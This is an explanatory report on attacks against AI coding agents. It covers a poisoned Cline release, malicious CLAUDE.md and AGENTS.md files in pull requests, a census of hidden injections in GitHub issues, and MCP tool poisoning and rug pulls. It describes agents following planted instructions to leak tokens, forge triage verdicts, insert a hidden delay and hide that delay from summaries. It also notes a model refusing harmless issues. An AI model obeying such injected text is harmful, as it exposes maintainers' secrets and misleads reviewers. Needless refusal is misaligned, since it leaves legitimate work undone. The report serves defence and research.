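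Reading the source code would not have helped either, because the attacker changed only the package on npm and Cline's repository looked normal. A model that resists injection better would have made no difference on users' machines, because the injected text never reached the agents there. These users had chosen a genuine product and got it from its official source, unlike someone who picks up a malicious skill in a marketplace.

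The one public warning came on 9 February, when Khan advised users to stay on a known good version of Cline and turn off automatic updates. Anyone who followed this advice for eight days avoided the malicious release. But on 11 February, Cline told Khan that its users did not need to do anything.

It is worth teaching users to pin versions and to wait before installing new releases, because both habits work even if users don't know how an attack began. Likhith reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, and that Cline replaced it within eight hours. A rule against installing any release less than two days old would have kept it out. StepSecurity sells such a rule as a check on pull requests, which protects a project that lists Cline as a dependency but not a developer who installs the CLI directly. Blocking installation scripts would also have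 kept OpenClaw from being installed, though some packages don't work without their scripts.

A careful user might have noticed that version 2.3.0 lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow that built it. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases had one, but Rizwan writes that Cline's releases "now include" attestations, so some earlier releases may have lacked them. Plate points out that people can check attestations by hand only for the few packages they choose themselves. A project may depend on hundreds or thousands of other packages, and for those the package manager would have to block any version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one.

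Maintainers could have seen far more, including the workflow file with its open setting, Khan's report from 1 January, the odd failures at the end of that month and his warning that a token still worked. Each gave them a chance to prevent the release before any user was at risk. Training on injected issues should therefore go first to the people who write workflows and hold publishing tokens. It has to cover caches and token revocation as well as prompts, because a maintainer who understood only prompt injection might have thought a read-only triage job was safe.

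## Pull requests that add instructions for the agent reviewing them

An attacker can try to steer a reviewing agent through the files changed in a pull request, as well as through its title or description. The changed files can include an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. An agent that loads this file takes its standing guidance from the person whose code it is reviewing.

### How an unmerged file becomes project guidance

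A review workflow usually begins with a checkout, which copies the project onto a temporary machine called the runner. For a pull request, GitHub's checkout step typically copies a merge commit, a trial version of the project with the proposed changes already applied. The agent needs this version to run tests or follow a change across files, but the copy also includes any instruction file that the contributor has added or edited.

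The harness loads that file when the agent starts, before the agent reads the pull request's description or changes and before any maintainer has accepted the file. Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted memory, Codex looks for AGENTS.md in the project's folders, and Claude Code Action instructs Claude to always follow CLAUDE.md.

Newer models increasingly refuse malicious instructions in a pull request's description, which the harness presents as part of the task. They have less reason to refuse those in an instruction file, because the harness presents the file as coming from the project's maintainers and the model can't tell that a stranger wrote it.

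Jafar Isbarov of Virginia Tech and three colleagues measured the difference in *GitInject*, published in June 2026 and later revised. For each run, they created a temporary GitHub repository, installed a working agent workflow, opened a hostile pull request or issue, and checked what the agent did. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs each.

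One attack targeted the agent's judgement. The pull request added a module to protect a website's forms against forged requests, but the module compared secret tokens in a way that could help an attacker guess them. Claude reported the flaw when there was no instruction file. When the researchers added a CLAUDE.md saying that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons, Claude called the comparison appropriate and raised only unrelated points.

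Another attack targeted the token that the workflow uses to act on the repository. By default, GitHub's checkout step saves this token in a file on the runner so that later steps can use it. A sandbox may hide the token from the environment of the agent's commands, but an agent that can read files can still find the saved copy and post it in its review.

The researchers tried similar attacks through both routes on nine models:

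| Model | Successful attacks through a description or issue | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
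| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a pull request description or issue, but seven followed the instructions in both instruction files. The contrast was clearest with Google's API key. Gemini CLI keeps the key from the commands the agent runs, but the program that starts those commands still has it. All three Gemini models followed an instruction to recover the key when it was in GEMINI.md, but not when it was in the description.

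Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction files, so changing the model can help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both, so a team can't assume that its next model will solve the problem.

On GitHub, each attack either worked in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. With only five runs, an attack that always failed could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks ten times for each route. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 20 reworded instruction files worked and all 20 reworded descriptions failed, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular wording.

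The same two attacks worked through CLAUDE.md on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code. On Hugging Face, Claude also revealed a token when the instruction was in the pull request description, which it had refused to do on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face workflow didn't separate the description from the project's own guidance, but they did not confirm this.

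### Results by provider, and a changed trigger

*GitInject* covers 23 pairings of an attack with a provider's workflow, and 15 of them succeeded against at least one model. All five attacks on Codex worked, as did five of eight on Gemini, three of seven on Claude and two of three on Cline. These counts are a poor way to rank the products, because the researchers tried different attacks on each, and two of the five attacks on Codex worked only with GPT-4o mini, an old model.

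All four providers were vulnerable to an attack that runs up the owner's bill without stealing anything. The attacker writes an extremely long description that keeps the agent working. With Opus 4.7, this cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request.

In one workflow, the researchers changed the trigger from `pull_request`, which Google's published example uses, to `pull_request_target` so that the job would have access to its secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key depends on the new trigger, so it threatens only maintainers who have made the same change.

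The Claude and Codex workflows ran on the plain `pull_request` event, the usual safe choice. It keeps a stranger's code from running with high privileges, but the researchers point out that an agent can still follow instructions the stranger wrote. A pull request from a fork normally gets no provider key under this event, so in many public projects the review would fail before the agent had read anything. The risk is greater where maintainers have arranged for automatic review of outsiders' changes, and inside organisations, where colleagues, or someone using a colleague's stolen account, open pull requests from the main repository.

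A GitHub search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini. Nobody has counted how many of them let an outsider's pull request reach the agent.

### What each defence costs

The researchers tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also checked whether the workflows could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

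| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Stop checkout from saving the token | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 4 | 2 |
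| The same, with trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

One line in the workflow file (`persist-credentials: false`) stops checkout from saving the token, and it had no downside in these tests. The researchers recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's checkout step, with or without an agent. The setting doesn't protect the model provider's key, which the harness holds separately.

Restricting the agent's tools blocked the tested thefts that needed a shell, but it also blocked one review task that needed one. It did not stop the attack involving the flawed security module, because the attacker only wanted the agent to leave something out of its review. Letting the agent advise but not merge has a similar weakness, since a maintainer who trusts the misleading review may still merge the change.

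Removing Markdown files stops CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md from reaching the agent, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes. Agents also load other types of file. Gemini CLI reads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test attacks through these files. Vendors keep adding to the files their agents load, so a workflow that removes a fixed list will miss more of them over time.

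Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack in the test because outsiders no longer got an automatic review. A hostile instruction file that someone had already merged would still take effect.

*GitInject* leaves out workflows in which a maintainer approves each run. A maintainer could have stopped all nine attacks by refusing approval, but once a run is approved, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step. Approval therefore helps only if the maintainer looks at the changed files first.

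Some of these results may already be out of date, because the researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing them. Underhill also reports that, after Novee's findings, Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust in automated runs.

### Why practice with mock tools can mislead

Benchmarks for prompt injection often use mock tools, which return invented results instead of running commands. Isbarov's team compared three such benchmarks with what happened on GitHub, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. On GitHub, the attack succeeded in 14 of them.

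AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded on GitHub (71.4%), the fewest of the three, and reported success for 8 of the 55 that failed there. InjecAgent and ToolEmu each missed all 14. Their results still matched GitHub's more often overall (79.7%, against 73.9% for AgentDojo), because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed.

The mock shell had no saved token to return, so an agent could do what the attacker wanted and still appear safe. The false alarms arose because the simulation lacked the sandbox and network limits that block some attacks on a real runner. AgentDojo's miss rate is based on only 14 successful attacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The researchers add that these benchmarks weren't designed to imitate a CI runner, and that a more detailed simulation would do better.

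In a training lab with mock tools, developers practising attacks and defences may watch an attack fail and credit a setting that made no difference. Mock tools are good enough for learning to spot a suspicious instruction file. But to learn which settings protect a token, developers need a real workflow in a throwaway repository with worthless credentials. *GitInject* comes with public code for this, and a run takes one or two minutes.

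Trainees should also try their attacks from an outsider's account. Claude had suggested an attack to the researchers that used a failing test's output to make an agent move a release label to unreviewed code. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers tried it from a stranger's fork, GitHub never started the workflow.

### An instruction file written by a dependency

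An instruction file can also appear after checkout without being in any pull request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's AI Red Team wrote a malicious Go library and used it in a small project in Codex's cloud service. When the library ran during the build, it checked for a sign that it was inside Codex and then wrote its own AGENTS.md.

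The developer in this test had asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex followed the instructions in the new file and inserted a five-minute delay at the start of the program. It also used a code comment to ask AI systems that summarise changes to leave out the delay, and the pull request's summary didn't mention it. The attack worked even though the project had no internet access, because the harm was in the code itself.

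NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and in August it concluded that the risk was not significantly higher and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious library can already run code. That reasoning holds for access, but removing the library doesn't remove what an agent has written into the project's own source code.

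A reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the delay, which was visible in the changed code. The AGENTS.md file was untracked, meaning Git was not recording it, so a reviewer might never have seen it in the pull request. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes, neither of which depends on the reviewer.

A year later, Novee found a weakness in OpenAI's own workflow that also came from AGENTS.md. According to Underhill, the agent could write to the file, so an attacker's instructions carried over into the next stage. This time OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input.

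A pull request can pass an agent's review and still be unsafe for other agents. In the case known as Ghostcommit, a pull request that passed AI review later led some agents, but not others, to leak secrets.

### Whether the developer's wording matters

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Payload* that the kind of task a coding agent was given in a poisoned repository affected the risk far more than the wording of the request. They planted data-stealing code in copies of 20 open-source projects and ran Codex, using GPT-5.4, 1,920 times. They gave it four kinds of task and worded each request in four ways: plain, chatty, very brief, or vague with typing errors. Codex could run any command without approval.

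| Task | Runs in which the planted code sent data out | Runs in which Codex warned the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent inspects build files when it installs a project but treats test files as something to run. However, they put the hostile code in a build file for the installation task and in a test file for the others, so the choice of file may explain part of the difference between tasks. The choice of file can't explain the gap between running tests and fixing bugs, since both tasks used test files. One possible explanation for that gap is that an agent fixing a bug never runs the test containing the hostile code.

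The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with plain requests, 26.5% with misspelt ones, 21.1% with chatty ones and 20.5% with very brief ones. Only the difference between brief and plain requests was statistically significant (p = 0.036). That result is tentative, because the researchers chose these styles after seeing them stand out in a trial on part of the same material.

The paper gives two opposite explanations for the effect of brief requests. The agent may explore more and discover the hostile file, or it may do less work and stop before reaching the file. The evidence favours the second explanation. In the pair of runs compared in detail, the agent made 37 tool calls after the brief request and 52 after the plain one. Brief requests also did not lead to more warnings overall. Nor did they help developers get their work done safely, as Codex finished the task without triggering the attack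 in 40.5% of runs with brief requests and 42.5% with plain ones.

Written security rules also helped little. Adding them to ordinary skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack still succeeded in 22.3% of runs, almost the same as with no skills or rules. The warning often came after the code had run. When an agent tests a stranger's code, a sandbox with no network access and no secrets protects the developer better than a carefully worded request.

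The attack succeeded least often with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, in 6.6% of runs. But the paper records no completed tasks for those runs, so the rate may be low only because the agent did less.

### A worked review of a file list

Suppose a stranger opens a pull request titled "Add CSV export" on a project that uses coding agents. The maintainer reads the list of changed files before approving any workflow or opening the branch with an agent on a laptop. Changes to some of these files need approval from a named reviewer who knows what the file controls.

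| Changed file | What it can do | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| `src/export.py` | Changes the program itself | Any maintainer |
| `docs/export.md` | Explains the feature, though an agent may read it too | Any maintainer |
| `AGENTS.md` | Guides the reviewing agent now and, if merged, other agents later | Whoever is responsible for agent settings |
| `.gemini/commands/export.toml` | Adds a custom command with its own instructions | Whoever is responsible for agent settings |
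| `.github/workflows/review.yml` | Sets what starts the agent and which tools and secrets it gets | Whoever is responsible for CI workflows |
| `setup.py` | Can run code during installation | Whoever is responsible for builds |
| `tests/conftest.py` | Runs code whenever someone runs the tests | Whoever is responsible for the test set-up |
| `poetry.lock` | Selects exact versions of dependencies | Whoever approves dependencies |

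The AGENTS.md file should stand out, because a CSV export doesn't need one. The maintainer can ask the contributor to remove it or propose it separately. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Vaughan (2026) recommends treating AGENTS.md as code and requiring a review before anyone merges a change to it. He also recommends blocking agents in automated runs from writing to the file, since a malicious issue can lead an agent to weaken its own rules for later sessions.

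Hostile guidance can look reasonable. The CLAUDE.md that made Claude overlook the flawed module described an ordinary division of labour between two teams. A reviewer who knows the organisation would notice that the security team it described didn't exist, or had never agreed to review that code. The reviewer should also use an editor that shows invisible characters, because the Rules File Backdoor, a 2025 attack, used them to hide instructions in such files.

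Reviewers should check the test set-up as carefully as the build file, because Codex often ran the planted test code. Whoever reviews the test set-up should follow every call to another script. In half of the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the altered file contained only a call to a script several folders down, which did the stealing. The lockfile's reviewer should check that the feature needs each new or updated package, since a dependency can write its own instruction file.

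GitHub can require approval from named reviewers before a merge, but an automatic agent may read the pull request's AGENTS.md as soon as an outsider opens the pull request. The maintainer therefore also needs to approve outsiders' workflow runs by hand, or have the workflow delete their instruction files before the agent starts.

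## How often GitHub issues and pull requests carry hidden attacks

Live tests show what an attacker could do to an agent on GitHub, but not how often anyone tries. Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for real attempts. Their census, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, published in November 2026, found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI systems, of which only 43 were attacks.

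### How the researchers counted

Two thirds of the items, 95.1 million, come from a crawl of every public issue and pull request that people and bots opened from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million come from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The archive extends coverage back to August 2025 and adds comments and code reviews, which the crawl leaves out, but it is sparse. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl, and it has lacked pull request descriptions since October 2025.

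The researchers first searched one month of GitHub text for phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 123 candidates, but 116 were false positives, mostly ordinary English or people discussing and testing prompt injection. They then searched for text hidden in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but most agents receive. After a filter removed the routine markers that bots leave, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. One language model screened these, and a stronger model checked the items the first one flagged, which left 13,141.

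Many projects give contributors a template for issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the template into each new item. In 60% of the 13,141 items, all the hidden text came from the project's own template. The researchers removed these and reviewed the other 5,251 by hand, looking at the full item, the repository and sometimes its code. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 of them, and the reviewers resolved disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

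Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. This includes traps that owners set for other people's agents, but not tests of their own. The census excludes 11 harmless probes that were plainly security tests. It also excludes 30 items with commands aimed at ordinary CI workflows instead of agents. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes 83 examples of this separate threat in 61 repositories.

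The true number of attacks is certainly higher than 43. The census leaves out visible text, so it would have missed the pull request title that Guan used against Claude and the issue title in the Cline case. It also leaves out code, commit messages and instruction files, and the screening models may have missed some hidden attacks. The census found no attacks in comments, but it sampled so few that this is weak evidence that comments are safe.

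### Four uses of hidden text

People hide text from other people on GitHub mostly for harmless reasons, even when they are writing to an AI system.

| Use | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration: a project directs its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Content override: someone steers what an AI system writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
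| Defensive text: a project restricts or exposes agents | 345 | 15% | A template tells agents not to edit the section reserved for a person |
| Attack: someone turns another party's agent against that party | 43 | 2% | An issue tells a project's agent to reveal a token |

Content override is usually a convenience, but about 11% of it consists of plans written for an AI system and hidden from human reviewers, so a person and an agent reviewing such a pull request read different text. Traps are a rare form of defensive text, making up only 4% of the examples in the crawl. An example is a request that any automated agent add three robot emojis to the title.

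In first-party orchestration, a project's agents or maintainers leave hidden markers, which are short notes for other agents or scripts to read. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden marker on the issue, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread to check that its claim was the earliest. In another, a script uses a marker to choose which Copilot agent should handle an issue. Between June and September, the practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests, and from 11 projects to 69. It accounts for most of the growth in all hidden text for AI systems, which rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million.

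Anyone who can comment on a thread can type the same marker. The researchers found 47 markers, in ten projects, that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. A stranger could forge an approval if the program that reads the marker doesn't check who wrote it. The researchers did not examine whether these programs make that check, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker, so the danger is plausible but unproven. Maintainers can remove this danger by having agents accept markers only from the project's own bots and members. For approvals, a label or a check status that only maintainers can set is safer than a hidden comment.

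### The 43 attacks

Attackers put 39 of the 43 attacks in issues and four in pull requests. Issues are where an outsider's text first reaches a triage agent. The attacker typically wrote a believable report, then added the hidden instructions after it. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project runs: a triage agent in 17 cases, an agent in a CI workflow in five and a reviewing agent in two.

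Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets. One was an issue filed in Google's Gemini CLI repository in July 2026 that looked like a bug report about keys containing special characters. Its hidden text claimed to put the agent that looks for duplicate issues into a maintenance mode, and instructed it to copy the workflow's GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it.

Another 16 attacks were meant to make an agent do an extra task. One account carried out 11 of them on a single day in June by filing the same issue in 11 of its own repositories. The issue contained instructions for any agent working on it to star the account's other repositories and follow the account. A more subtle attack targeted a small game bot whose owner uses a coding agent to build features that players request. One player requested a new command and added hidden text asking for it to secretly award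 a million points whenever somebody used it.

The remaining eight attacks were attempts to forge an agent's verdict. In a Microsoft repository, a hidden note in an issue said that the issue had already passed review and instructed the triage agent to let it through. If the agent had obeyed, it would have admitted a hostile issue that its check was meant to stop.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of six large vendors: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and the search company Elastic. Excluding the 11 issues from the one account, the share is 19 of 32. In nine attacks, the hidden text named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow files. These nine took more preparation than the prompt injections Google found in an archive of the public web, which were mostly experiments and pranks by individual site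 owners.

Some of these attackers may have been researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several of the targeted projects pay for vulnerability reports. Nakibly and Babo still count them as attacks because such a service can receive real secrets too. A rule against new accounts would have stopped few of the attacks. In the 35 attacks where the attacker's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old.

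On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared, but the account with the 11 repositories had removed seven of those itself. Only one targeted project had deleted the attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue. A maintainer who finds hidden instructions should delete the issue or edit the instructions out.

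The researchers also checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, where an attack would affect visitors' agents instead of the project's own. They found text for AI systems in 107 repositories and attacks in four, two of which were copies of the other two. In one attack, the project's lead developer added text telling any language model that read the page to buy a digital token. The text for AI systems was in HTML comments in 105 of the 107 repositories and in invisible characters, which feature in many demonstrations, in only one. A developer looking for hidden instructions should therefore start with the page's raw text.

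### Replaying the attacks against five models

To test whether the attacks could work, the researchers replayed all 43 offline. They gave each model the issue or pull request, a short system message for the role the attacker had targeted, and four mock tools. They recorded the tool calls in each model's first response and executed none of them. Each model saw each item twice, once in full and once without its HTML comments.

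| Model | Followed the hidden instructions, of 43 | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer without the HTML comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of these eight failures involved triage agents, which faced 17 attacks, so Luna complied with about 41% of the attacks in that role. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the agents most exposed to strangers may also be the easiest to fool.

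Opus resisted every attack, but in half of its runs it did so by returning nothing, which protects the project's secrets but leaves the issue unsorted. It gave no answer to six items even after the researchers had removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text. Haiku and Sonnet often did better by completing the task and naming the attack. A maintainer whose agent sometimes refuses needs a way to pass those issues to a person, or genuine reports will be missed.

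No model followed the attackers' instructions once the HTML comments were removed, but the study's design makes this result less impressive. The researchers searched issues and pull requests for attacks only in HTML comments, and they counted an action as compliance only if the same model did not take it when the comments were missing. A filter for HTML comments would have stopped these 43 attacks, but it would not stop an instruction in a visible title. It would also delete the markers that a project writes for its own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write.

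The zero success rates for the other four models also need some caution. Each model faced each attack only once, so the test could easily have missed a success rate of a few per cent. The researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step, and their system messages only approximated those of the real projects. They also used mock tools, whereas *GitInject* triggered real workflow runs.

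### Why one attack in 3.3 million is a misleading average

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. This base rate, the chance that an item is an attack before anyone has checked it, largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct.

Suppose a company installs a check that catches every hidden attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items. In 3.3 million items, it would catch the one attack and raise 3.3 million × 0.001 = 3,300 false alarms. Each alarm would have about a 0.03% chance of being real. Someone who had to review every alarm would probably stop reading them carefully long before the real attack arrived, as developers do with permission prompts.

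In the census, for example, after the researchers had removed the template text, their models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and manual review confirmed 32 of them. The false alarm rate was only about seven per million items scanned, far below 0.1%, yet there were still 31 false alarms for each correct one. The models had labelled the other 11 attacks as content override, so a team that investigated only the attack label would have missed them.

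But the average covers all of GitHub, including many projects with no agent to attack, and attackers choose their targets. Novee found more than 100 public repositories with set-ups like the ones it had attacked, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The maintainers of these projects face very different odds of attack from the average.

GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the item numbers in the Gemini CLI repository allow a rough estimate of how often they carry attacks. The first known attack there was number 21573, in March 2026, and the fourth was number 28901, in August, which makes four attacks in 7,329 items.

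| | All of GitHub | Gemini CLI, March to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items per known attack | 3.3 million | About 1,800 |
| False alarms per attack, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 3,300 | About 2 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.03% | About 35% |

The estimate is crude. The period starts and ends with an attack, which exaggerates the rate, and Gemini CLI is one of the most frequently attacked projects in the census. But the researchers may have missed attacks before June, because they had only the archive's sparse sample for those months. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a check that would be useless across GitHub would still be well worth having on this repository.

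The check has to run before the triage agent and be able to block it, because the agent would usually finish before a maintainer responded to an alarm. Nakibly and Babo also advise maintainers never to let a triage agent's verdict open a security gate by itself.

GitHub has a stricter default for automations, which start its Copilot agent in response to events: they ignore events caused by people without write access to the repository. This would keep out nearly all the outsiders in the census, but maintainers of a public triage agent would have to turn it off because the agent is meant to read what outsiders write.

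## Tools and plugins that change after a developer approves them

The attackers in the GitHub census were outsiders whose text nobody had approved. Developers, by contrast, choose their tools and usually click to accept them, but a supplier can often change a tool after the developer has accepted it. Whether anyone notices depends on what changed and what the harness checks.

### How a tool's definition reaches the model

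Model Context Protocol's *Tools* describes how a coding agent gets its tools from an MCP server. The harness requests a list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one, which the harness puts in the model's prompt. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the server and adds the result to the prompt. The server may be a package that runs on the developer's computer or a service that another company operates.

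A harness can ask for approval when the developer adds the server, and again before a tool runs. The protocol leaves most of this to the harness. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model can use. The security advice for harnesses in *Tools* covers confirming sensitive operations, showing the tool's input and keeping a log. It doesn't mention asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes.

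Tool definitions also change for good reasons, such as a new feature or a clearer explanation. A server that supports change notices should notify the harness when its list of tools changes, and the harness then requests the new list. Claude Code supports these notices, so its tools can change without the developer reconnecting to the server. The published message flow has no step for a person to review the changes between the notice and the new list. A malicious server can also skip the notice, because the harness will eventually request the list again, for example when the developer next starts the agent.

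According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current specification, from July 2026, removes the opening handshake and sessions, and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. A security team that requests the list should therefore see what the developers see, as long as the server follows the rule. The harness can also keep a copy of the list for a period that the server sets, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when announcing the release candidate. This reduces traffic, but it isn't pinning, because the harness takes whatever the server offers next when the period ends.

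Vendors disagree on how far they should protect developers from servers the developers have approved. In October 2026, Pillar Security described a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that let a remote MCP server run code on a Windows machine while the developer was logging in to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the company behind OpenCode fixed the flaw without an advisory, but replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", the set of attacks it tries to prevent. On that view, developers who add a server vouch for its operator for as long as the connection lasts, which is a lot to expect of someone who needs the tool only briefly.

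### Three changes that can follow one approval

After a developer approves a tool, any of these can happen:

- The server sends a new description, so the model reads different text.
- Someone changes the code that runs when the agent uses the tool, and the description stays the same.
- The supplier publishes a new version of a package, and the developer's machine installs it.

A package update can also bring a new description, but the changes are worth separating because they leave different traces and need different controls.

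Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer on 1 April 2025, defined a rug pull in MCP as a change to a tool's description after the tool has been approved. The attack builds on what they call tool poisoning, in which the description contains instructions for the model that the user doesn't normally see.

Researchers tested tool poisoning on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also included instructions for the model to read a credentials file and a private login key and pass both along in an extra parameter. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog showed a short summary, and even the expanded view hid the key that was about to leave the machine.

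In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and a malicious server that offered a similar addition tool. The addition tool's description included an instruction to send all emails to a different address. Cursor followed it even when the user had named another recipient. It never called the malicious tool, so the log of tool calls showed only the trusted email tool. This attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, works because the model reads every connected server's definitions in the same prompt, so one supplier can write instructions about another supplier's tool.

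The security vendor PolicyLayer describes a demonstration from the same month in which Invariant Labs combined these methods. An attacker's server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the user launched the agent, the server sent a new tool description with instructions to forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, genuine WhatsApp server. According to PolicyLayer, this attack works against any harness that remembers approvals but doesn't compare a tool's current definition with the approved one.

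A developer who read the description on the first day would have found nothing wrong. On the second day, a permission prompt for the WhatsApp message might have revealed the attack if it showed the whole message and the recipient. Only the harness could have detected the cause, a change to the description between launches.

An approval can also remain in effect after the approved program has been replaced. In August 2025, the security company Check Point published a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136. A project's repository can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the developer to approve a server from this file only once, so if somebody later replaced the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking.

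An attacker with write access to a shared repository could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then change the command. The new program would run on each colleague's machine. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by asking for approval again after any change to the entry.

The new command was at least visible to anyone who reviewed the commit, because the file is part of the repository. A colleague who had only downloaded the latest code and opened the editor would have had no reason to look. The fix works for both because it ties the approval to what the entry contains.

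A change to a remote MCP server may leave developers nothing to review. Red Hat (2026) points out that what the server returns can change without a commit, a review or a CI workflow run. A plugin can pin the server's address, but that doesn't control what the server returns.

**A new package version.** The postmark-mcp package let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled. The previous 15 versions had done only what was advertised. Postmark said it had not published the package and had no connection with it. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, but like Cline's download count, this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

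The agent sent the right message to the right person, and the developer saw a successful result. The change was in the sending code, so the tool's definition did not have to change. A developer could have avoided the package by checking the publisher's name against Postmark's own website, or found the extra recipient later by looking at the full record of sent emails. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the new line out, but many MCP set-ups fetch the newest version whenever the server starts. Removing the package from npm stopped new downloads but not the copies that people had already installed.

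Editor extensions carry the same risk. In *TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (Help Net Security, 2026), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido said that somebody had briefly put a backdoor in Nx Console, an extension with 2.2 million installations. Users caught it in 11 minutes, but Eriksen said many machines update themselves in that time.

### Whether rug pulls have happened outside the laboratory

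Sources differ on whether these attacks have happened in the wild, mostly because they count different things. PolicyLayer is right that the WhatsApp demonstration was "documented research, not an in-the-wild compromise", and Koi is right that postmark-mcp was the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

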